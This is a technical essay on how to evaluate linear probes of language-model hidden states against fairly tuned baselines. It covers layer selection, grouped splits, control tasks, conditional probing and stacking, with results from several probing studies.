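In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to predict whether the proposed answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite each question and its answers in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. They then asked four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, yes or no. They trained the probe, a logistic regression on the model's state at the last question token, on the textbook versions of 400 questions, which gave 800 labelled statements.

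The study's three baselines were not trained. Entropy is averaged over up to 20 tokens of the model's reply. Self-consistency is the share of three sampled replies that agree with the greedy one. P(True) here is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table shows the published AUROCs, averaged over the four styles.

| Model | Probe | P(True) | Self-consistency | Entropy |
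|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.718 | 0.669 | 0.609 | 0.589 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.710 | 0.668 | 0.619 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.663 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.462 |

The baselines have enough information but no labels. Entropy and self-consistency use generated text, which the probe can't use, and P(True) comes from the same prompt as the probe. The probe's lead of 0.13 to 0.31 over entropy therefore reflects both the hidden state and the 800 labelled statements used for training. P(True) nearly matches the probe on the two larger models without any labels. It equals the sigmoid of the logit margin between "Yes" and "No", so it ranks the statements exactly as the margin does.

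Fitting a baseline on the entropy score alone would not help much. Llama's entropy has an AUROC of 0.365 on the casual style, and reversing the score would raise this to 0.635. But a baseline fitted on textbook statements, as the probe was, would not reverse the score, because its AUROC on those statements is above chance (0.598). A better baseline would be a logistic regression on the margin, the entropy and a few dozen of the largest logits, trained on the same 800 statements as the probe. Since the margin alone ties with the probe on Llama, this baseline might well beat the probe.

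The study also needs a fitted text classifier as a baseline. On questions from a different medical exam, the probe's average AUROC was only 0.561. The AUROC stayed at 0.559 when Claude expanded 100 of these questions into the longer format of the first exam without changing the answers, but rose to 0.727 when Claude rewrote the answers as well. The probe may therefore depend partly on how Claude words correct and wrong answers, and a classifier trained on the same text could use that cue too.

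### The same effort for every input

Training the probe and its baselines with equal effort may require different classifiers or settings, because their inputs differ. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, nearly all non-zero, while a TF-IDF vector is mostly zeros and a set of output scores may have only five entries. A penalty on large weights that suits one of these inputs can work badly for another. Sandoval and Topcu's text baseline, for example, had a fixed penalty, so poor tuning may explain part of its deficit.

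Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that a fair comparison gives each input the probe that suits it best. They choose that probe by its evidence,

evidence = ∫ p(labels | inputs, θ) p(θ) dθ

where θ stands for the probe's weights and p(θ) for how plausible those weights are before training. The evidence is low for a probe that is too simple to fit the labels. It is also low for one that is too flexible, because such a probe spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels. Across 28 tasks, the best choice varied. A linear probe was enough for random vectors, while states from the language model BERT sometimes needed a neural network. On some grammatical tasks, simple static word vectors came out ahead of BERT.

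Most researchers can use a simpler method, trying the same number of settings for each predictor and choosing among them on the same validation data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this on 113 datasets. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and researchers hope that each number stands for a recognisable concept. Earlier work had reported that probes trained on these lists did slightly better than ordinary probes.

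The study tried five baseline methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, with ten settings each. For each dataset, it picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded that method's test score. It then repeated the procedure with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse-autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding these probes did not improve the average score with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, sparse-autoencoder probes did no better with noisy labels and did worse on shifted test data.

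One apparent success shows how a weak baseline can mislead. The table gives the share of datasets on which the sparse-autoencoder probe won:

| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Ordinary probe | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| all tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| best of both | best of both | 8.7% |

Letting the sparse-autoencoder probe use every token made it look much better. Then Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probe a way to use every token too, by learning how much weight to put on each, and more than half of the wins disappeared. (The last two rows cover 60 of the datasets.)

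The supposed advantages in interpretability mostly disappeared too. One latent in a sparse autoencoder separated AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Logistic regression on ordinary hidden states revealed the same flaw in the dataset, and a classifier given only the last character could exploit it.

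All these predictors read hidden states, so none is a matched baseline in the sense used here, but the lesson about effort also applies to matched baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more work on sparse-autoencoder probes might reverse their result, provided the baselines get the same work.

### Picking the best of many layers

A researcher can train a probe on any of 30 or more layers, while an output score used as the baseline usually has only one version. If the researcher tests every layer and reports the best, the comparison is between the highest of many probe results and a single baseline result.

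Choosing the best of several probes by their test scores can raise the reported score even when there is nothing to find. On 100 correct and 100 wrong statements, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 15 such probes would have an average AUROC of about 0.57 if their errors were independent.

The medical study chose the best layer on its test statements, separately for each model and style. A control in its appendix suggests how much this can raise scores. Probes trained on shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622 in one case. The real probes probably gained less, since many layers scored about the same. Still, when Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto chose one layer per model using only its textbook score, the average drop from textbook to the other styles grew from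 0.095 to 0.160. Some of that difference may be real, because different styles may be easier to read at different layers, but a monitor used on a new style would have no test scores for choosing the layer.

Nested selection solves the problem:

1. Set aside one part of the data as an outer test set.
2. Divide the rest into inner folds, and use them to compare every layer and penalty.
3. Retrain the best combination on all the data outside the test set.
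4. Score it once on the test set.
5. Repeat with a different test set, and average the scores.

Di Cicco followed this procedure in the study of programming tasks. Layer 30 was best most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, and layer 29 was best in 13. The average score is sound, but these results give little support to a claim that the model represents correctness at one particular layer.

With a separate evaluation set, researchers can use a version that needs less compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and picks the earliest layer with the highest score, without using the evaluation sets. Whichever version researchers use, they should choose the baseline's features and settings in the same way.

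### Related items on both sides of a split

Rewritten versions of one question must not end up in both the training and the test data, just as states from one chain of reasoning must not. In the medical data, each question appears in eight versions, one for each combination of style and answer. A grouped split puts all eight in either the training data or the test data.

The medical study now uses grouped splits for its main results, but an earlier version did not. It tested the other three styles on all 500 questions, including the 400 whose textbook versions the probe had trained on:

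| Style | All questions | New questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.704 | 0.631 |
| Casual language | 0.723 | 0.696 |

The overlap raised the scores by 0.042 on average and made the drop from textbook style look like 0.053 instead of 0.095.

The comparison with the output baselines still seems to use the older probe scores, since the probe's averages there match the middle column. On new questions only, the probe's average falls from 0.764 to 0.712 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.770 to 0.728 for Llama-3-8B. P(True) scores 0.755 and 0.770 on these models, and it needs no training, so the overlap doesn't raise its scores. The paper concludes that the probe matches P(True) on the larger models, but on new questions the probe scores about 0.04 lower on both. This comparison is rough, because the P(True) scores may cover different statements and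 the test set has only 100 questions.

Leaks can favour the baseline over the probe, because a fine-tuned text classifier can also memorise answers and may do so better than a linear probe. Both predictors therefore need the same grouped split.

*READER* (2026) trains probes to identify which language model wrote a response, and it combines the two remedies. It keeps all the responses to a prompt in the same fold, chooses the layer using the inner folds, and tests the retrained probe once on the outer fold.

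### Control tasks

Even with clean splits, a flexible probe can succeed by memorising labels for the words it meets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe reads the hidden state at each word and assigns one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The control task replaces these tags with random ones:

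1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Suppose that "run" draws the tag "preposition" and "dog" draws "verb":

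| Word | Sentence | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | They run daily. | verb | preposition |
| run | The run ended. | noun | preposition |
| dog | The dog slept. | noun | verb |

Grammar doesn't help predict the control tags, so the probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and memorize its tag. For words that aren't in the training data, its prediction is only a guess.

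Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

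Selectivity controls for the probe's capacity to memorise, but it doesn't show whether the information was already easy to get from the text. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that a table that gives each word its most common tag is right 89.9% of the time on text from the same newspaper collection. A highly selective probe can still do worse than a text classifier, so a control task can't replace a matched baseline.

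Belinkov points out that control tasks are also hard to adapt to labels for whole sentences or answers. A probe can learn a word's random tag and apply it in new sentences because the word occurs many times, but a question may occur only once, in which case learning its random label doesn't help the probe predict the labels of the test questions. One solution is to attach the random labels to something that recurs, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does with token positions.

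Shuffling the labels, as in the medical study, is a different test because it leaves no rule that carries over to new cases. Even a probe that can memorise a great deal should score about 0.5 on those cases. The test can expose biased layer selection or a faulty split, but it can't show that a probe detects correctness rather than the style of the wrong answers, because shuffling destroys both signals.

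### Where selectivity misleads

The control task relies on the assumption that success with random tags comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption fails. Their method has no separate classifier. They put the word to be tagged at the end of the prompt and a trained sequence of 200 vectors at the beginning. GPT-2, with its weights fixed, then predicts one of the new tokens that stand for the tags. They also ran each method on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

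| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: control tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Neural network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods because it is the best at learning random tags. But on the random network, its accuracy is barely above the 12.6% achieved by always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least by itself. The two tests give different results because accuracy on the control task also depends on the network. Prompting's accuracy on the control tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7% when GPT-2 was replaced with a random copy. Low selectivity can therefore mean that a network makes words easy to identify, even if the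 probing method itself has little capacity.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues object to the idea of selectivity. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and the hidden states encoding it, so they favour the most accurate probe, however complex. They also question penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their low accuracy on control tasks favours those that memorise badly.

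Pimentel and colleagues change the input instead of the labels. They compare each BERT state with a simpler vector that depends only on the word, and train 50 versions of the classifier for each kind of input. The classifier trained on word vectors is in effect a fitted text baseline that gets the same tuning as the probe. For English, the average uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. BERT's states reduce it to 0.23 bits and the word vectors to 0.39. BERT does better than the word vectors in only 5 of 11 languages.

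Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the distinction between the probe and the states is real. They write a probe's log loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, and I(T; R) is the information that the state R gives about T. KL measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions from that state. A low loss can therefore come from informative states or from a well-trained probe. They also show that, with perfect randomisation, changing the labels gives nearly the same measure as changing the inputs.

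Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments give this equivalence little support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and log loss gives similarly low correlations. The proof also doesn't cover the word vectors of Pimentel and colleagues, which are far from random and contain a good deal of information about the tag.

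The formula is still useful for comparing a probe with a baseline. If the baseline reads the input B, subtracting the probe's loss from the baseline's gives

lead = [I(T; R) − I(T; B)] + [KL of baseline − KL of probe]

If B is the whole text up to the probed position, the data-processing inequality means the first bracket can't be positive. Any lead the probe has must then come from the second bracket, with the baseline falling further short of its best possible predictions than the probe does of its own. This may be because the text is hard to use, which is what a probing study hopes to show, or because nobody trained the baseline properly. Both can have the same effect on the final score, and only careful training of the baseline can rule out the second.

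### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the network's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random ones. The researcher runs the same text through this untrained network and trains the same type of probe on its states. This probe's score must come from the text, the architecture and the probe's own training, so the difference between it and the original score shows how much the network's training contributed.

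Zhang and Bowman made this comparison with LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. They predicted parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 detailed labels for a word's grammatical role. The table compares their language model trained on 63 million sentences with an untrained network and with a baseline that assigns each word its most common tag.

| Task and share of labels used | Trained network | Untrained network | Most common tag |
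|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertags, 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Supertags, 1% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe on an untrained network with random weights scores within about 3 points of a probe on the trained network when both use all the labels, but the gap grows to 20 points when they use only 1% of them. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's hidden states preserve the identity of nearby words, so a probe with enough labels can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. To check, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the classifiers did better with the untrained networks than with any of the trained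 ones. The trained network's advantage in tagging must therefore come from something other than a better record of the neighbouring words.

Comparing a probe with a text classifier at a single training size can mislead. The classifier may score lower than the probe when both are trained on 400 labels, but match it when both are trained on 40,000. Plotting both scores against the number of labels would show whether the hidden state contains something the classifier can't learn or only lets the probe learn from fewer labels.

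An untrained network can be a very weak baseline, so it can't replace a good text baseline. Probes on Li and colleagues' random GPT-2 tagged at most 47.9% of words correctly, while Zhang and Bowman's table of common tags reached 89.9% on a different collection of text. For a probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct, the baseline would be a second probe trained on the untrained network's activations for the same prompts, with labels still taken from the trained model's answers. If the original probe beats the second one, training has made correctness easier to predict from the activations, but a fine-tuned text classifier might still predict it just as well.

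## Measuring what the hidden state adds

Once the probe and the baseline are both well trained, a researcher can compare them in two ways. The head-to-head difference is the probe's score minus the baseline's. The conditional gain is the score of a predictor given both the baseline features and the hidden state, minus the baseline's score. Only the conditional gain measures what the hidden state adds to the baseline features.

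### Two coin flips

Suppose a label records two fair coin flips, so it takes two bits to specify. The baseline's input contains only the first flip, and the hidden state contains only the second. Each leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the head-to-head difference between the two predictors is zero. But together they determine the label, so adding the hidden state to the baseline gives a conditional gain of one bit.

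The table keeps the same baseline and changes what the hidden state reveals.

| Hidden state reveals | Head-to-head difference | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|
| the second flip | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| the first flip | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| both flips | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| neither flip | −1 bit | 0 bits |

The first two rows have the same difference, although the hidden state is essential in one and redundant in the other. A simple identity connects the two measures. If s is the score, B the baseline features and R the hidden state, then

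s(B, R) − s(B) = [s(R) − s(B)] + [s(B, R) − s(R)]

The left side is the conditional gain. On the right, the first bracket is the head-to-head difference and the second is what the baseline adds to the hidden state. The difference therefore understates the gain whenever the baseline has useful information that the probe can't get from the hidden state.

The example is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the baseline captures only part of the information in the text. Real baselines are also limited this way, because they either use only a few features of the text or extract its information imperfectly.

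### Usable information

To measure a gain in bits, we need a definition of information that takes the predictor's limits into account. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* starts from a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors we allow, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing X is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

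Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true label y after seeing x. The infimum picks out the best predictor in the family, so H_V is the lowest average log loss the family can reach. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and guessing a fair coin flip costs one bit. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

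where H_V(Y) is the best loss without X. If the family contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, V-information is the familiar R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of Y.

The definition requires that predictors in the family can ignore their input, for instance by setting the input's weights to zero. Extra input therefore can't make the best predictor worse, so V-information is never negative. An estimate from real data can still be wrong, but the paper proves a bound on the error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for more complex families, which may overfit when there are few labels.

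The conditional form is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The baseline and the combined predictor must use the same family of classifiers. If the baseline is a logistic regression and the combined predictor is a neural network, the difference in their performance also includes the benefit of switching to a better classifier.

The choice of family can change the conditional gain. Suppose the label is now 1 if the two flips differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip alone helps to predict the label, but both together determine it, so the gain is one bit with an unlimited family. A logistic regression on the two flips can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 every time, so its gain is zero. With a small neural network, the gain would again be one bit.

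An unlimited family of predictors is no use for probing, though, because it could compute the hidden state from the text. The gain over a baseline with the full text would then always be zero.

### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing*, by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, turns the conditional form into an experiment:

1. Join the baseline vector and the hidden state into one long vector, [B; R], and train a probe on it.
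2. Replace the hidden state with zeros, [B; 0], and train a second probe of the same kind.
3. Subtract the second probe's test score from the first's.

The zeros keep the input the same length, so both probes belong to the same family. They carry no information, and any other constant would work as well. Training the second probe on B alone is also acceptable. If the score is negative log loss, the result estimates the conditional V-information.

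The paper uses the method to study where language models encode information about grammar. Its baseline is the model's layer-0 embedding, a vector that depends on the word but not on the rest of the sentence. Earlier head-to-head comparisons had suggested that information about parts of speech decreases in later layers. But those layers might only be losing information about the word's identity, which the embedding already provides.

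The table shows this for RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, with 17 part-of-speech tags. The figures come from the log losses in the paper's appendix. The embedding alone leaves 0.336 bits of uncertainty about the tag.

| Layer | Bits left, hidden state alone | Bits left, both | Head-to-head difference | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
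| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the head-to-head difference falls by a fifth, but the conditional gain falls by only 3%, so the hidden state still contains almost all the information the network computed from the surrounding words. At layer 12, adding the embedding to a linear probe's input recovers 0.045 bits that the probe can no longer extract from the hidden state alone.

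The older model ELMo has two layers above its embedding. For the same tags, the head-to-head differences are 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, and the conditional gains are 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer's deficit therefore falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 when the probe also has the embedding.

Conditioning somewhat narrows the gap between RoBERTa's layers for labels that describe how one word in a sentence depends on another, but it doesn't change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

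The sentiment results also show that trained probes can fall short of the best predictor assumed in theory. In theory, the gain can't be smaller than the difference, because extra input can't hurt the best predictor. Yet for sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the paper reports a gain of 0.17 bits and a difference of 0.18. Adding the embedding to RoBERTa's layer-4 state also raises the sentiment loss, from 0.545 to 0.549. These small discrepancies give a sense of how much error such estimates contain.

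### Stacking five kinds of output information

A word-embedding baseline is easy to join to a hidden state because both are dense vectors of the same size. But the baseline for a probe that detects errors in a model's answers may include thousands of word counts, a few log-probabilities and a chosen letter. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) handle this mixture by fitting a separate classifier to each kind of information and then combining the scores.

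They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks in cybersecurity. In the open-recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and must supply its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other task, the model picks one of four options. The baseline has five blocks:

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
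|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | the identifiers in the answer | the chosen letter |
| Surface form | length, layout, number and position of identifiers | option lengths and shared words |
| Text content | the full response | the text of the chosen option |
| Generation signals | token log-probabilities, entropy, agreement across samples, stated confidence | margins and entropy over the four letters, agreement across samples |
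| Prompt | the prompt and the type of task | the question and all four options |

Agreement across samples requires extra generations, so this baseline has somewhat more information than a matched one. The hidden state comes from a layer 70% of the way through the network, a depth fixed in advance. The researchers average the states over the identifier tokens for open recall and take the state at the answer letter for multiple choice.

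The method for combining the blocks is called stacking:

1. Hold out a fifth of the data for testing, keeping all answers to one prompt together.
2. On the rest, fit one logistic regression to each block and another to the hidden state, tuning each penalty by cross-validation.
3. Score every training case with a version of each classifier that did not train on that case.
4. Train a second-level logistic regression on the five columns of block scores. Train another on the same five columns plus the hidden-state scores.
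5. Refit the first-level classifiers on all the training data, score the held-out cases, and compare the two second-level predictors.

The third step keeps the second level from relying too much on the text classifier. With as many as 100,000 text features, that classifier can nearly memorise its training labels, so its scores on the training cases would be far more accurate than its scores on new ones. The design also gives each block its own penalty, which addresses the tuning problem that arises when sparse word counts and dense hidden states go into one classifier.

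Stacking can't find patterns that only appear when particular words and particular hidden-state values occur together, because the second level receives one number for each block and adds the numbers up. For example, it would fail on the coin-flip label that depends on whether two flips match. The measured gain therefore applies only to this way of combining information, and a more flexible method might find a larger one.

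Li, Ma and Wang also check that the stack hasn't wasted any of its ingredients. If the combined baseline did worse than one of its own blocks, the hidden state could produce a "gain" just by making up the loss. They therefore require two things:

- The combined baseline must not fall more than 0.02 AUROC below any single block.
- The combined predictor with the hidden state must beat every single block.

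All four combinations of model and task pass both checks, after allowing for sampling error. In the first check, however, the best block for Qwen on multiple choice, the generation signals, scores 0.8256 alone, slightly more than the full baseline's 0.8198. About 0.006 of the published gain of 0.0289 therefore makes up for the full baseline's shortfall against that block, and the gain over the block itself is 0.023.

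The AUROCs were:

| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Head-to-head difference | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | −0.0451 | +0.0016 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | −0.0564 | +0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | +0.0094 | +0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | +0.0451 | +0.0596 |

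The probes' standalone scores are a misleading guide to how much they add to the baseline. Both probes score much higher on open recall, where they add almost nothing, than on multiple choice, where they add the most. On open recall, they score about 0.05 below the baseline but still improve it slightly when combined with it, so the difference between probe and baseline can be negative even when the gain from adding the probe is positive.

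### Why recall leaves so little to add

On open recall, the label depends only on whether an identifier exists, and the answer contains the identifier. A classifier given only the identifiers reaches 0.9826 for Qwen. In the main split, no prompt appears in both the training and test data, but the same identifier can, so this classifier can do well by memorizing which identifiers were real.

A split by identifier would show how much of the baseline's performance comes from memorizing identifiers. Li, Ma and Wang planned one but couldn't run it, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the answers into a single group. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five sets and redefined the labels and hidden states so that each test fold covered one set. For Qwen, the baseline fell to 0.8094, the probe to 0.8319 and the two together to 0.8379. The gain from combining them, compared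 with the baseline alone, rose to 0.0285, similar to the gain on multiple choice.

This task differs from the original, as they point out, and the baseline no longer clearly passed the first check. But the result suggests that the gain of 0.0016 may be specific to familiar identifiers. A monitor that has to handle new identifiers every day might gain more from the hidden state.

Better use of the hidden state changed the main open-recall result very little. The researchers turned each identifier into a short statement that it exists, and read the model's state at the end of the statement. The probe's standalone AUROC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the conditional gain only rose from 0.0016 to 0.0043. Most of what the improved probe had learned was already in the baseline. (Nearly all the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data, so the probe may have been remembering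 identifiers too.)

On multiple choice, the type of probe made more difference. Qwen's gain was 0.0289 with logistic regression but only 0.0045 with a neural network on the same states. With 1,750 questions, the larger probe probably overfitted. Bad training can therefore shrink the conditional gain if it affects the probe, or inflate it if it affects the baseline.

### How a weaker baseline raises the gain

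Li, Ma and Wang kept the hidden states fixed and changed the multiple-choice baseline. They first removed the generation signals, then restored them and added the model's full response to the text block.

| Model | Baseline used | Baseline | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | without generation signals | 0.5684 | 0.8251 | 0.2567 |
| Qwen | all five blocks | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
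| Qwen | five blocks with full response | 0.8221 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Llama | without generation signals | 0.5595 | 0.7816 | 0.2221 |
| Llama | all five blocks | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama | five blocks with full response | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

Without the generation signals, Qwen's conditional gain is almost nine times as large, yet the combined predictor is worse. This happens because the signals and the hidden state contain overlapping information. The model computes its scores for the four letters from its hidden states, so a probe near that computation can recover much of the scores' information about errors. When the signals are removed, the baseline gets worse by 0.251 because nothing else in it can replace them. The combined predictor gets worse by only 0.024 because it still has the hidden state. The gain grows by the difference between these two changes, 0.228.

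A study that left out the generation signals could therefore have reported that hidden states add 0.26 to "the output". That figure would be correct for its baseline but misleading about the model. Many of the studies in earlier sections used this kind of baseline, with text features but no output scores. Their improvements over the baseline may come largely from information that the logits would have supplied.

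The other change, adding the model's response to the text block, had little effect on Qwen, which usually answers with a single letter. Llama writes an explanation, and its median response is 886 characters long, but the original text block contained only the option it chose. Adding the response improved Llama's baseline by 0.022 and the combined predictor by only 0.001, which cut the hidden state's gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The hidden state already captured nearly everything useful that this text classifier found in the explanation.

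The remaining 0.0387 is some of the better evidence that a hidden state can improve on a broad set of output information. But the gain is over word and character counts, and a fine-tuned language model would probably extract more information from an explanation of that length. The probe is also limited, because it reads only the state at the answer letter. If Llama gives its letter first and explains afterwards, the baseline contains text that this state couldn't reflect, and a probe on the end of the response might add more.

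There are also some technical doubts. A fault in handling invalid numbers affected the generation signals for Qwen's open-recall answers. Rebuilding those signals gave gains close to the original figures, at 0.0028 on open recall and 0.0273 on multiple choice. Nobody has done the same check for Llama. Both models also ran in a compressed 8-bit form, and both tasks come from one field.

Because the gain can rise while prediction gets worse, Li, Ma and Wang recommend publishing the baseline's score, the probe's score, the combined score and the gain together. They also ask for a list of everything in the baseline. Readers need this list to check that two probes had the same baseline before comparing their gains.

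A change in the data can have a similar effect. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. The conditional gain from their hidden states, measured in R², fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on a different kind of data. The most that any linear predictor could have gained from the full input fell by about the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the smaller gain didn't mean that the hidden states had got worse.

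### Adding the baseline to the probe

Some studies instead start with a hidden-state probe and check whether adding a baseline feature improves it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, using probes that classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They trained the probes on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The baseline feature was the average log-probability the model assigns to the words in a sentence.

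On English tests of grammar, the probes did better than log-probability. Adding log-probability to the probe as an extra feature gave no consistent improvement across six models, probably because the hidden state already contains that information. A linear regression on the hidden state at the last token predicted a sentence's log-probability with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68.

This experiment measures the second bracket of the identity, which is what the baseline adds to the hidden state. A result near zero means that the conditional gain is about equal to the head-to-head difference, not that the gain is small. Here the probe leads, so the hidden state must add something to log-probability. Both gains are worth reporting because they can differ greatly. In Li, Ma and Wang's open-recall task, the baseline added 0.047 to Qwen's probe, while the probe added 0.0016 to the baseline.

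When log-probability is added as a single feature to a probe with thousands of inputs, the penalty on large weights can stop the classifier from using it fully, even if it is informative. Training a second classifier on just the probe's score and the log-probability would avoid this problem. The test also covered only grammar. Log-probability beat the probe on sentences that are grammatical but implausible, so adding it might well have improved the probe there.

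### Removing prompt length from the hidden state

Residualisation removes the baseline feature from the hidden state and tests what is left, whereas conditional probing gives the feature to both predictors. Di Cicco used residualisation to check whether the probe for code correctness was only detecting prompt length. Versions of the study report different figures, and those given here are from the latest, dated July 2026.

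For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts the number from the prompt's length in tokens, n, and subtracted the prediction:

h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ n)

Di Cicco fitted the constants aⱼ and bⱼ separately for each of the 50 splits, using only the training tasks. On those tasks, neither the adjusted numbers nor any weighted sum of them has any linear correlation with length. Di Cicco then trained a new probe to predict success from the adjusted states.

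| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original states | 0.881 |
| Probe with length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Removing length lowers the probe's score by 0.039, so length explains little of its success. Di Cicco also emphasises that the adjusted probe beats the length baseline by 0.185. That figure can be misleading, as it is neither a head-to-head difference nor a conditional gain. In the earlier example of two coin flips, the hidden state reveals both flips and the baseline reveals the first. Removing the first flip from the state leaves the second, so the adjusted state and the baseline are worth one bit each. The difference between them is zero, although the hidden state adds a full bit to the baseline.

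The right comparison for an adjusted state is usually chance. For ordinary least-squares regression, this is exact. If R̃ is the hidden state after removing the baseline B, then on the data used for fitting

R²(B, R) − R²(B) = R²(R̃)

B and R̃ together contain the same linear information as B and R. Because B and R̃ are uncorrelated, the shares of variance they explain add up, so the share that the adjusted state R̃ explains by itself is the conditional gain. No such equation holds for AUROC, but the same reasoning suggests comparing 0.842 with 0.5.

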